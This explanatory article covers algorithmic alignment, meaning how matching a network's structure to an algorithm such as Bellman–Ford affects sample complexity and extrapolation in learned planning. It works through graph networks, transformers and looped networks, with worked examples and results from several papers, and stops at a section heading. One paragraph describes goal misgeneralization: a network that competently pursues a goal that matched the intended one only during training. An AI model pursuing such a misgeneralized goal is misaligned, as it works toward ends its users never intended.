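# Does matching a network's architecture to an algorithm predict how learned planning generalizes?

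## Algorithms, architectures and extrapolation: the basic ideas

Neural networks can learn from examples to solve planning problems, such as finding the way out of a maze or the shortest route across a map. The training examples are usually small, because small problems take little computation to generate and solve. The trained network may then be used on problems that are larger, or that differ in ways nobody anticipated. Can we predict from its structure what it will do on them?

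Some researchers argue that a network whose parts match the steps of an algorithm will learn that algorithm from fewer examples and, under further conditions, will still execute it correctly on problems larger than any it trained on. They call this kind of match *algorithmic alignment*, which is unrelated to the more common use of "alignment" for aligning AI systems with human values.

### Planning and search

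A planning problem consists of states the world can be in, actions available in each state, a transition model that gives the state each action leads to, and a goal. LaValle's textbook section *2.1.1 Problem Formulation* defines the planner's task as finding a finite sequence of actions that turns the initial state into one of the goal states. Lazebnik and Hasegawa-Johnson (2017), in *CS440/ECE 448 Lecture 4*, give the example of a traveller in Arad, Romania, who has a flight from Bucharest the next day. The cities are the states, a drive from one city to the next is an action, and a plan is better if its total distance is shorter. Planning is therefore a search for a path through a graph in which the nodes are states and the arrows are actions.

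Search works out the consequences of actions before taking them. A basic version keeps a list of states it could reach but has not yet explored. It takes one state off the list, adds the states that follow from it, and repeats this until it finds the goal. It then traces the path back from the goal to the start to recover the actions. A memorized response repeats an action that was right in similar situations before, without working out its consequences. An observer may be unable to tell the two apart on familiar problems, but pure memorization runs out of storage as problems grow. A table could hold all 181,440 arrangements of the sliding-tile puzzle with 8 tiles, while the version with 15 tiles has about 10 trillion.

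A network might learn rules of thumb in training that fall between search and a lookup table, and some of them look a lot like planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The definition doesn't require an explicit model of the world to be built into the agent, so it can apply to a network that learned to plan through training alone.

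### Bellman–Ford on four nodes

The Bellman–Ford algorithm, which Lester Ford and Richard Bellman published separately in the 1950s, finds the shortest distance from one source node to every other node. It is simple enough to run by hand. Take a directed graph with the nodes s, a, b and c and these five edges:

- s to a, length 4
- s to b, length 1
- b to a, length 2
- a to c, length 1
- b to c, length 5

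At the start the source s has distance 0 and every other node has distance infinity, meaning "no route known yet". In each round, every node v looks at the edges that lead into it and updates its estimate:

d_new(v) = the smaller of d_old(v) and the lowest value of d_old(u) + length(u, v) over all edges from u to v

All nodes update at once, using only the values from the previous round. (Many textbook versions update the edges one after another, and can then finish sooner if the order happens to be lucky.)

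| After round | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In round one, a and b get their distances from their direct edges from s. The distance to c stays infinite, because neither of its neighbours had a finite distance to pass on. In round two, the path through b lowers a's distance to 1 + 2 = 3. In the same round, c gets the smaller of a's old distance plus 1, which is 5, and b's distance plus 5, which is 6. The improvement at a doesn't reach c until round three, when c's distance drops to 4. Stopping after round two would leave c with the wrong distance, 5, and the value itself doesn't show that it isn't final.

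In general, after k rounds a node's estimate takes account of every path with up to k edges. The shortest path to c, through b and then a, has three edges. A graph with n nodes and no negative edge lengths never needs more than n − 1 rounds, so larger graphs can need more rounds. Each round repeats the same small step, called the algorithm's *update step*.

The graph also shows how search differs from a memorized response. The best first move from s towards c is to b, and a network that had stored "from s, go to b" would get it right. If the edge from b to a lengthens from 2 to 10, the best route becomes s, a, c, with a total length of 5. Bellman–Ford finds this route with no change to its procedure, but the network with the stored response would still go to b.

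### Four kinds of network

A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) takes a fixed list of numbers and passes it through alternating layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. An MLP with five inputs could receive the five edge lengths above and output the distance to c, but it could not accept a sixth edge. Its architecture also lacks the rounds and the comparison between neighbours, so it would have to learn the whole calculation as one opaque function.

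A *graph neural network* (GNN) keeps a list of numbers, called a state, for each node and updates it in rounds. In each round, a small MLP turns the states of neighbouring nodes and the edges between them into messages. The node combines these messages by adding them up or taking the largest or smallest. On the four-node graph, a receives one message from s and one from b. Because every node uses the same modules (the network's trainable parts), the same GNN can run on a graph with four nodes or four thousand.

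Message passing in a graph neural network is already close to Bellman–Ford. Cappart, Chételat and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization and Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks*, match the two part by part. A node's state corresponds to its current distance estimate, a message to one candidate route, and the combining of messages to the choice of the best candidate. They write that, informally, a network aligns with an algorithm if the algorithm splits into parts that the network's modules can each easily model. The MLP then only has to learn how to add an edge length to a distance, rather than how to find shortest paths.

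A *transformer*, the design behind today's large language models, breaks its input into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. In every layer, each token gathers information from other tokens through *attention*, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens' content, and an MLP then processes the result. Suppose each of the five edges is a token and a final token represents a query for the distance to c. The final token can attend to "a to c, 1" and "b to c, 5", but it also needs the distances to a and b, which earlier layers must have computed. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) explains that attention in a graph network operates only along the edges of the graph, whereas a transformer treats every token as a neighbour of every other. (Language models usually restrict attention to earlier tokens.) The transformer therefore has to learn which connections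 matter, while a GNN receives them as part of its input.

A standard transformer also has a fixed number of layers, however long the problem is, and each token passes through them once. One layer can handle more than one step of the problem. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell which nodes are connected in graphs up to 3^L steps across, so three layers cover 27 steps. But the number of layers, which is set before training, still limits how long a problem the transformer can solve.

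A *looped network* relaxes that limit by applying the same layers repeatedly. A graph network that reuses its modules from round to round is also looped in this sense. If one pass carried out one round of Bellman–Ford, three passes would settle the four-node graph, and the same weights could run for 99 passes on a chain of 100 nodes. However, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) distinguishes the number of steps a problem requires from the number of passes the network makes, because a pass updates all positions at once and need not correspond to one step. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), more loops during training let a transformer learn longer chains of reasoning without extra parameters, but the gain was not proportional, as training with seven loops and with eight both reached 16 steps. More loops at test time can also do harm. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*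 (2026) attributes both the benefit and the harm to the same learned update, which at first carries information farther but eventually limits how far the network can safely extrapolate.

### What a network can represent and what training makes it learn

All of this describes what the architectures could do with suitable weights, but training may find quite different ones. As *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) notes, a network can learn something only if some setting of its weights can express it, and even then training may not find that setting.

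Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, demonstrated the gap between what an architecture can compute and what it learns from data. They used BERT, an early transformer language model, and small logic puzzles made up of facts, if-then rules and a statement that may or may not follow from them. They first set BERT's weights by hand so that one layer parsed the text and each later layer applied the rules once. This network solved every puzzle that needed up to ten steps. They then trained the same architecture on randomly generated puzzles of up to six steps. On new puzzles from the same generator it was almost perfect, with 95.5% correct even at six steps. On six-step puzzles from a second generator, which sampled the same kind of problem differently, accuracy fell to 57.3%.

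The trained network had learned a *shortcut*, a method that gives right answers on the training data without carrying out the intended algorithm. Shortcuts are easy to find in these puzzles because any given statement is more likely to follow when a puzzle has more rules, so just counting the rules beats guessing. Training on puzzles from both generators did not solve the problem, since accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2% on puzzles from a slightly altered third generator.

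*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) finds the same asymmetry across many tasks. It compares the predictions of seven theories of what transformers can do in a single pass with the behaviour of trained models. Predictions that a task would be hard held up much better than predictions that it would be easy. The paper points out that predictions of easiness tend to rest on hand-built constructions like Zhang's, which training may not find. A theory can also correctly predict that a task will be hard but give the wrong reason. The transformers in the study could not fit the training data for parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones), although others had already shown that a transformer can compute it. The obstacle seems to lie in the training process. A good structural fit therefore removes only one possible cause of failure.

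### Larger problems and other kinds of novelty

In machine learning, interpolation means handling test problems that resemble the training problems, and *extrapolation* means handling problems outside the range that training covered. Cappart and colleagues observe that adding nodes to the input graph is often enough to destroy most of a network's predictive power. This is a failure of *size extrapolation*, the ability to handle larger instances of the same kind of problem.

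Test problems can differ from training problems in more than size. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) also lists changes in how many neighbours nodes have and in the range of the numbers attached to them. Stretching the four-node graph into a chain of 100 nodes makes it larger. Increasing the b-to-c edge length from 5 to 5,000 leaves the graph's size unchanged but may push the network's inputs far beyond the training range. Changes in size often accompany other changes, which makes experiments hard to interpret. In some common types of random graph, nodes have more neighbours as the graph grows, so a test on larger graphs also tests the effect of having more neighbours.

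Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) show in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* that a network can reproduce every step of an algorithm on its training graphs and still fail on larger ones. They trained a graph network on breadth-first search, which marks the source node as reached, then its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes, and in 99% of them the search finished within five steps. The network could express the update step, and during training it received the correct set of reached nodes after every step. They trained it 23 times from different random starting points, and all 23 networks stayed exact on large mazes where the search takes up to 403 steps. But six of them failed on chains of densely connected clusters, where the search is much shorter, averaging 77 steps in the longest chains. These six had reproduced every step on all 6,000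 training graphs, but on the chains they began, after some correct steps, to mark nodes as reached before the search had got to them.

The number of neighbours each node has, an input that breadth-first search does not use, triggered the failure. Setting this input higher made the networks fail sooner, and holding it at a typical value removed the failure altogether. These networks could therefore extrapolate very far in depth and still fail on denser graphs. This pattern is not universal. In the same study, some runs of two other graph networks failed from a fixed step onward on both mazes and clusters, which suggests that the number of repetitions itself caused the failure in those networks. Theory offers little help in predicting which kind of failure will occur. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) reports that existing analyses mostly cover problems like those in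 training and offer limited insight into larger or structurally different graphs.

### Three senses of "generalizes faithfully"

Someone who says that a learned planner generalizes faithfully could mean that its answers remain correct, that it still runs the same algorithm, or that it still pursues the same goal. Showing that one of these is true does not show that the others are.

Even on a graph with four nodes, a network can give the right answer without following the algorithm. After two rounds, Bellman–Ford gives 5 for the distance to c, although the true distance is 4. A network that also gives 5 at that point is *emulating* the algorithm, including its wrong outputs, while one that gives 4 must be doing something else. Emulation concerns only outputs, so two systems with matching outputs may still work differently internally.

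Saldyt and Kambhampati wrote breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford directly into the weights of graph networks, then compared these with networks that had learned the algorithms by training. On graphs larger than the training graphs, the trained networks averaged about 95% accuracy for breadth-first search and 87% for Bellman–Ford. But their attention patterns resembled the algorithm's only in the early steps, and there was no strong relation across networks between accuracy and closeness to the algorithm. A network can encode the same computation in many ways, so a trained network may run the algorithm without resembling the hand-written version. Still, the trained networks were also poor at predicting the algorithm's intermediate results beyond the early steps, which is harder to explain by a difference in encoding.

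A network can learn the wrong goal even if it does everything else correctly. In the four-node graph, the destination c is also the node farthest from s. Suppose the same were true of the marked destination in every training graph. "Go to the marked node" and "go to the farthest node" would then produce the same routes, so training scores could not show which goal the network had learned. On a new graph whose marked node is close to the source, the network might compute every distance correctly but follow a shortest path to the farthest node instead. Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralization* when a network competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that agreed with the intended one only in training.

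## How a matching structure reduces the examples a network needs

In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, the paper that introduced algorithmic alignment, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) proved that an MLP can compute anything a graph network can on inputs up to a fixed size. Yet MLPs do badly on many reasoning tasks that graph networks learn well. Since either network could do these tasks with the right weights, the difference must come from what each one learns from a limited set of examples. The paper measures how well a network's structure matches an algorithm and relates that measure to the number of examples the network needs.

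### Counting examples

The *sample complexity* of a task is the number of training examples a learner needs for it. Suppose a training procedure receives M random examples of a target function g and returns a function f. For a chosen error ε and failure probability δ, the procedure succeeds if a new input x from the same distribution satisfies

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε with probability at least 1 − δ

The sample complexity C(g, ε, δ) is the smallest M for which the procedure succeeds.

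To define alignment, take a network with n modules and look for n functions f₁, …, fₙ such that the network would compute g if each module computed its own function. The network then aligns with g to degree M if

n × (the largest C(fᵢ, ε, δ) of any module) ≤ M

A smaller M means a better match. In this paper, a GNN that runs seven rounds on a shortest-path problem has eight modules, one MLP for each round and another that turns the final states into an answer. If the hardest of the eight steps took 1,000 examples to learn (an invented figure), M would be 8,000. An MLP used alone has one module, so n is 1, but that module must learn all of Bellman–Ford, and M is the number of examples that takes.

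Why should the whole loop take more examples than the steps? Xu and colleagues extend an earlier bound for very wide two-layer MLPs trained by gradient descent. It covers functions that are sums of powers, g(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ(βⱼ·x)^pⱼ, where each power is 1 or an even number. The number of examples needed is then at most of the order of

(Σⱼ pⱼ |αⱼ| ‖βⱼ‖^pⱼ + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Every term in the function adds to the total, and terms with higher powers or larger coefficients add more. A step that combines two numbers has few terms, while a loop over many objects has at least one term per object. Feeding each round's result into the next can also multiply the powers.

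### The saving on pairwise differences

The paper's corollary applies this bound to the sum of squared differences between all pairs among ℓ numbers, g = Σᵢⱼ(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)².

The message MLP in a one-round GNN only has to compute (x − y)² for a single pair, because the architecture adds the results across pairs. In the form above, (x − y)² is one term with β = (1, −1) and power 2. Since ‖β‖² is 2, the term contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the sum in the bound, however many objects there are.

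An MLP receives all ℓ numbers in one list. It needs a separate term for every pair, whose β has a 1 in position i, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Each term again contributes 4, and there are about ℓ² of them, so the MLP's bound is larger by a factor of order ℓ². With 25 objects, there are 600 ordered pairs of different objects, and the sum is 2,400 instead of 4. In effect, the MLP has to learn the same squared difference separately for each pair of input positions, because nothing in its architecture connects the weights for different pairs.

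Jegelka describes this result as a gap between upper bounds, which is weaker than a proven advantage. The MLP's bound gives a number of examples that is sufficient, but the MLP might need far fewer. Only a lower bound for the MLP could rule that out, and the corollary doesn't provide one.

### From single steps to the whole network

The main theorem states that if a network aligns with g to degree M, then M examples are enough for the network to learn g, with error and failure probability of order ε and δ. It rests on three assumptions:

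- Learning is stable. If a module's training inputs shift slightly, the function it learns changes by at most L₀ times the largest shift.
- The modules train in sequence, with labels for each. Every module after the first takes the slightly wrong outputs of earlier modules as its inputs, but its labels come from the correct algorithm.
- The learned functions are Lipschitz, meaning that none of them magnifies a difference between two inputs by more than a fixed factor L₁.

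The proof bounds how much the error can grow from one module to the next. Suppose the values that reach a module are off by e. Training on inputs with errors of that size shifts the module's learned function by up to L₀e, and another wrong input at test time shifts its output by up to L₁e. Adding the module's own error ε gives a new error of at most (L₀ + L₁)e + ε. For a fixed number of modules, the final bound is a constant times ε, but the constant can be huge. If L₀ + L₁ is 2, the bound after ten modules in a row is 1,023ε, even before the errors of many neighbours add up. Jegelka notes that the theorem's constants absorb its dependence on the number of modules and the size of the graph. For long plans, which may need many rounds, the guarantee could be too weak to be useful.

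### Four experiments

Xu and colleagues tested the framework on four tasks, using separate random problems for training and testing. They tuned every network until it fitted its training set perfectly, so that differences in test accuracy would reflect generalization. Besides MLPs and GNNs, they tested Deep Sets, which applies one MLP to each object separately, adds up the results and passes the sum through a second MLP. Deep Sets can combine information about individual objects, but it has no module that processes a particular pair of objects together.

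The simplest task gave the networks 25 treasures, each with a location, a value and a colour, and asked for the difference between the highest and lowest value. After 50,000 training examples, the MLP was right on 9% of test problems and Deep Sets on 96%. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value first, the MLP reached perfect accuracy, because sorting reduces the task to subtracting the first value from the last, which is simple even for an MLP.

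In a harder task, networks had to name the colours of the two treasures farthest apart, after training on 60,000 examples. Deep Sets fell to 21%, while GNNs scored above 90%. Always guessing the same pair of different colours would score about 6%. Distance depends on a pair of objects, but Deep Sets can only add up facts about single objects. No function f can satisfy distance(x, y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, because setting y = x gives 0 = 2f(x), which would make f, and therefore every distance, zero.

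The third task was a shortest-path problem in the form of a game. A trainer starts at level zero and must defeat one particular monster out of ten, fighting others on the way to gain levels. The cost of each fight is the distance travelled multiplied by the difference in level, and the networks had to predict the lowest total cost without seeing this formula. The lowest-cost routes had three to seven steps. With 200,000 training games, only GNNs with at least four rounds generalized well, reaching 94% accuracy with four rounds and 95% with seven. Doubling a smaller training set from 40,000 to 80,000 games raised the four-round GNN's accuracy by 23% and that of Deep Sets by 0.2%. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that a better-matched network learns more from each example.

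Bellman–Ford would need seven rounds here. To explain why four were enough, the authors point to a variant that works from both ends. After four rounds, it has found the cheapest routes of up to four steps from the start to each monster and from each monster to the target. Joining two of these routes at the best midpoint covers routes of up to eight steps.

The last task was to decide whether any subset of six whole numbers between −200 and 200 adds up to zero. This *subset sum* problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance, and the paper predicted that GNNs would fail. It also tested a network that mirrors exhaustive search. This network passes each of the 63 non-empty subsets through the same small network and takes the maximum of the results, so it only has to learn how to check one subset. It reached 98% accuracy with 40,000 training examples, and the other networks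 did much worse. Sample complexity doesn't measure computation, however, and with 30 numbers this network would have to check more than a billion subsets.

### Graph networks and dynamic programming

Bellman–Ford is an example of *dynamic programming*, which solves a problem by first solving smaller versions of it and storing their answers. Xu and colleagues write its general form as

Answer[k][i] = Update(Answer[k−1][j] for all j)

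A dynamic programming algorithm repeatedly computes new answers from earlier ones. A round of a graph neural network (GNN) has the same structure, with the answers as node states. "What Can Neural Networks Reason About?" (Xu et al., 2020) concludes that a GNN with enough rounds should learn any such algorithm from few examples if the update is simple. It also shows that some questions about images and predictions about colliding objects fit the same form.

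Their prediction for subset sum rested on the premise that dynamic programming cannot solve NP-hard problems, which is too strong. *KNARsack* (Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. This problem is NP-hard, but dynamic programming solves it in a time that depends on the size of the limit. The same approach works for subset sum. An algorithm can go through the numbers one at a time and mark which totals are reachable, and six numbers in the range used have at most 2,401 possible totals. This algorithm needs a place for each total, but the GNNs in the subset sum experiment had a node for each number. Their failure may be due more to the choice of nodes than to NP-hardness. The knapsack network has a node for each possible capacity. On problems of the size it trained on, it chose exactly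 the right items about 91% of the time, against 39% for a network that predicted the items directly. It also had the correct intermediate tables as training labels, so the improvement cannot be attributed to structure alone.

Dudzik and Veličković (2022) observe in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* that the original paper demonstrated the link on only one algorithm, Bellman–Ford. They break dynamic programming into three operations. *Expand* lists the subproblems that a problem depends on, *score* computes what each contributes, and *recombine* merges the contributions. If each subproblem is a node in a graph, the edges are the dependencies that *expand* lists.

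They then describe both kinds of computation with one template, the *integral transform*. It copies values from where they are stored to where they are needed, combines the values that meet there into a message, and merges the messages that arrive at each destination. Bellman–Ford and a GNN differ in the arithmetic they use. Bellman–Ford combines a distance and an edge length by adding them, and merges messages by taking the minimum. A GNN uses ordinary multiplication and addition on real numbers, and also processes the messages with an MLP. With the right choices, the template yields the Bellman–Ford formula exactly.

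The template also helps locate mismatches. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds the distance between every pair of nodes by checking whether a detour through a third node would be shorter, so it needs messages for triples of nodes. A standard GNN only has messages for pairs. Dudzik and Veličković built a GNN with messages for triples and tested it on 27 textbook algorithms, using problems from outside the training distribution. The average score rose from 35.0% to 39.1% on algorithms that work mainly with edges, and from 35.4% to 36.3% on the others. The larger gain came where the theory predicted it, but the scores stayed low. In a separate test on Floyd–Warshall itself, the score rose from 7.5% to 9.0%.

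Even a well-matched update step can be hard to learn. Dudzik, von Glehn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Asynchronous Algorithmic Alignment with Cocycles* that in most steps of a dynamic program, only a few nodes have new information to send. On a chain of 100 nodes, each round of Bellman–Ford changes one distance and leaves the other 99 unchanged. A standard GNN updates every node in every round, so it must also learn to reproduce values exactly, which is not trivial.

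### Where the guarantee stops

The value of M depends on which algorithm the analyst considers. Xu and colleagues compare finding the best decomposition to finding the Kolmogorov complexity of an output, the length of the shortest program that produces it, which no general procedure can compute. Any decomposition with an acceptable M suffices for the guarantee. But a large M may only mean that the analyst hasn't thought of the right algorithm, so the framework is better for explaining why a network succeeds than for predicting that one will fail. In the monster game, an analyst considering only Bellman–Ford would have expected four rounds to be too few. The two-ended algorithm explains the result afterwards, though the test scores don't show that the network runs it.

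A matching structure can reduce the examples a network needs, but it doesn't guarantee the best accuracy. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi et al., 2024) compared graph neural networks (GNNs) and transformers on whether two nodes in a graph are connected. With 1,000 training graphs, the best GNN scored 94.0% and a transformer with 60 million parameters scored 92.9%. With 100,000, the GNN improved only to 94.4%, while the transformer reached 98.0%. Across tasks, the paper found that GNNs do better on simple local ones when data is scarce, and transformers do better on those that depend on distant parts of the graph.

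The theorem also assumes labels for every module, which practitioners rarely have. They usually train *end to end*, adjusting all modules at once from the final answer. The four experiments suggest that a good match still helps under this kind of training, but Xu and colleagues left extending the theory to it for future work.

Later theory covers a related case, in which a system generates a sequence by applying the same learned step T times, as a language model does when it writes text. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) showed that the number of examples needed grows at most logarithmically with T if the training data include every intermediate step. If the data include only final answers, the number can grow in proportion to T, and fitting those answers may take an impractical amount of computation. In *Sample Complexity of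 Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved that with every step visible, the number need not depend on T, provided the step is learnable. With only final answers, almost any rate of growth between constant and linear occurs for some family of steps, so there is no general figure for how much data the intermediate steps save. This reduction depends on reusing one step, because a system with a different function at each step needs examples in proportion to T even when the training data include every step. The number of modules n plays a similar role in the definition of alignment.

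In *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, Le and Weber (2026) handle the missing labels differently, by starting from a large network that has already learned the task. They prove that this network can be distilled into a GNN whose structure matches the algorithm if simple pieces of the algorithm can be computed from the network's activations by a linear formula. The procedure is efficient only when the graph size is fixed, the number of rounds is constant and the update rule is small.

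End-to-end training can also leave a well-matched architecture with weights that do not carry out the algorithm, which *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) calls the "algorithmic alignment gap". Požgaj and colleagues had a similar problem with the knapsack network. They first tried to train the part that builds the table together with the part that reads the solution from it, but training was too unstable. When they trained the reading part separately, it generalized worse if it could see the items' values, which the algorithm doesn't need at that stage. They concluded that it was learning a shortcut instead of learning to navigate the table.

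Finally, the theorem covers only test problems from the same distribution as the training problems. In all four original experiments, training and test problems had the same number of objects (25 treasures, ten monsters or six numbers). A network that satisfies the guarantee could still fail on a game with eleven monsters.

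## Why correct extrapolation needs the right operations built in

The original alignment theorem assumes that test problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines cases where they don't. It first analyzes how a plain MLP behaves outside its training range, then uses the result to explain why some graph networks work on larger graphs and longer edges while others fail.

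### Straight lines beyond the data

Their main results concern MLPs that use the ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at zero, so a network built from weighted sums and ReLUs is also made of straight pieces. Many short pieces can closely fit a curve where there is training data, but beyond the last bend the network's output continues in a straight line.

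*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a network that learns x² from examples between −3 and 3. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so beyond 3 the network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 the line gives 27 instead of 36, and at x = 30 it gives 171 instead of 900.

Every ReLU network has finitely many pieces, so it must become straight eventually. Xu and colleagues proved something about how soon. Take any direction v from the origin and go a distance t along it. For a two-layer ReLU network f, and any further step h > 0,

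[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)] / h → β_v as t → ∞

The slope β_v is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

In their experiments, the networks' predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range. The team tried more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and training settings. For each combination, they picked 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to 100 predictions along each, starting at the edge of the training range and moving outwards. R-squared, a measure of fit that equals 1 for a perfect line, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. A straight line fitted to x² over the same span would have an R-squared of only about 0.96.

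An MLP can therefore match a function far from its training data only if that function is nearly straight along each direction from the origin. The team trained MLPs on inputs between −1 and 1, or in narrower ranges, and tested them on inputs up to 10. The MLPs failed on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. They could extrapolate the sum of absolute values, which bends at zero but is straight along every direction from the origin, though only with some training settings.

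Replacing the ReLU with another function changes which targets a network can extrapolate. Two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer ones did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. Rocha and colleagues tested the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in transformers. Their network learned x² between −3 and 3, but at x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. They limit the claim that networks extrapolate along straight lines to those with unbounded outputs and no normalization of their internal values. Transformers normally use such normalization, so the claim doesn't carry over to them directly. Rocha and colleagues also point to evidence that networks with many inputs can drift towards a constant output rather than follow a straight line.

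### Recovering a linear function

If the target function is linear, continuing in a straight line can be correct, but this still depends on the training data. Suppose the target is g(x) = x and every training input is positive. The function |x| fits these examples equally well, and a ReLU network can represent both functions, so the data don't determine what the network should output for negative inputs.

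Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network converges to a linear target, as the number of examples grows, if the training distribution includes points in every direction from the origin. With d inputs, 2d examples are enough if there is one in each direction along each of d perpendicular axes. In the experiments, error was small when the training data covered all directions, but much larger when the researchers held one input constant or allowed only positive values for some inputs.

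Rocha and colleagues distinguish two requirements, *representability* and *observability*. The network must be able to express the target exactly, and the training data must single out the target from the other functions the network can express. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but examples from three of the teeth don't determine the other 47.

### Building in the minimum

A graph network contains MLPs, so its ability to extrapolate depends on what those MLPs have to learn. Here is the Bellman–Ford update for a node v beside the updates of two graph networks:

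| Method | Update of node v in round k |
|---|---|
| Bellman–Ford | d_k(v) = minimum over u of [d_{k−1}(u) + length(u, v)] |
| GNN with minimum | h_k(v) = minimum over u of MLP(h_{k−1}(v), h_{k−1}(u), length(u, v)) |
| GNN with sum | h_k(v) = sum over u of MLP(h_{k−1}(v), h_{k−1}(u), length(u, v)) |

In each row, u runs over the nodes with an edge into v. If v also counts as its own neighbour at length 0, it can keep its old distance. The GNN with the minimum carries out Bellman–Ford exactly if its MLP learns the linear function h_{k−1}(u) + length(u, v). The GNN with the sum has no built-in minimum, so its MLPs have to compensate.

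Suppose both networks trained on edge lengths between 1 and 5, and we then multiply every length in the four-node graph by 100. In round two, node a receives candidate distances of 0 + 400 = 400 from s and 100 + 200 = 300 from b, so the correct result is 300. In the GNN with the built-in minimum, the MLP only has to do these two additions. If it has learned addition, extending that function linearly beyond the training range still gives addition, and the minimum returns 300.

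The other GNN adds the two messages before any module has compared them. Its MLP must encode each candidate x so that a later module can recover the smaller candidate from the total. Inside the training range, an MLP with enough bends can do this approximately. Far outside it, the MLP's output is a straight line, px + q, and the total at node a is 700p + 2q. Two candidates of 350 would produce the same total, although their minimum is 350 and not 300, so no later module can recover the minimum from the total. Giving the MLP several outputs doesn't help, because the same argument applies to each.

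Xu and colleagues call the stricter kind of match *linear algorithmic alignment*. A network has it for a task if it could compute the right answer with a linear function in place of each MLP. Ordinary algorithmic alignment requires only that each module's step be easy to learn, and a nonlinear step can be easy to learn from examples but still go wrong outside their range. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that, for any error tolerance, some training set from a limited range will teach a linearly aligned network to stay within that tolerance outside the range too. They hypothesize only that such a training set exists, so a particular training set may still fail.

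Nonlinear operations other than a minimum can also work. For example, a network that takes logarithms, adds them and exponentiates the result can multiply numbers with only linear modules. A researcher can also apply the nonlinear operation to the inputs beforehand instead of building it into the architecture.

### Tests on graphs and gravity

The simplest of the three tests was to find a graph's maximum degree, the largest number of neighbours any node has. Counting neighbours is a sum, and the only nonlinear step is picking the largest count. The test used one-round GNNs trained on 5,000 graphs with 20 to 30 nodes and tested on graphs with 50 to 100. GNNs that took a maximum over the nodes extrapolated well if their training graphs were varied enough, while those that took a sum did not.

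For this task they also proved a sufficient condition on the training graphs. Four numbers describe each graph: its maximum degree, its minimum degree, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. The GNN with the maximum learns the right function if the training set includes four graphs whose lists of numbers are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A training set of cycles can't meet this condition, because every node in a cycle has two neighbours, and a network could fit all of them by always answering 2. Errors were indeed higher after training on cycles, ladders or graphs in which every node had four neighbours. Training on trees and on random graphs worked well. Training on complete graphs, in which every node is connected to every other, also worked well, so the condition isn't necessary. Complete graphs don't meet it because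 their maximum and minimum degrees are always equal, so at most two of the lists can be independent.

For shortest paths, the GNNs trained on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths from 1 to 5. The test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes and edge lengths of up to 10. GNNs with a built-in minimum extrapolated to these graphs, but GNNs that summed their messages did not. However, every chosen pair of nodes had a shortest path of at most three edges, so three rounds of message passing were always enough. The results are therefore good evidence about larger graphs and longer edges, but they are no evidence about plans with more steps than those in training.

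The right architecture wasn't enough here either. When the team varied the density of the training graphs, test error followed a U-shape, highest after training on very sparse or very dense graphs. The team suggests that networks trained at these extremes learn degenerate solutions. This could happen because a very sparse graph such as a chain has only one route between two nodes, so the network never has to compare routes. In a very dense graph, there is nearly always a short detour, so the answers vary little and a rough guess already scores well.

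The third test was the *n*-body problem, in which a network predicts how objects move under each other's gravity. The system had three stars, and the network predicted each star's velocity a moment later. The acceleration of star u is proportional to

sum over other stars v of mass(v) × (position(v) − position(u)) / distance(u, v)³

The original inputs contained the masses, positions and velocities, so the MLPs had to learn the division by the cubed distance. These GNNs did not extrapolate well to masses twice as large as in training, or to stars 1 to 20 metres apart after training on distances of at least 30 metres. Other GNNs also received the term inside the sum as an input for each pair of stars. This term adds no new information, since the network could in principle compute it from the other inputs, but the MLPs then only had to learn linear functions, and extrapolation improved.

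All three tests support the hypothesis, and in all three the built-in operations made much less difference inside the training range than outside it. But the researchers had to know the law of gravity to write the improved input for the *n*-body problem, which is most of that law, and somebody had to know that shortest paths need a minimum. The researchers acknowledge that finding the right operation often takes expertise in the task or a search over many models.

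### How much is proved

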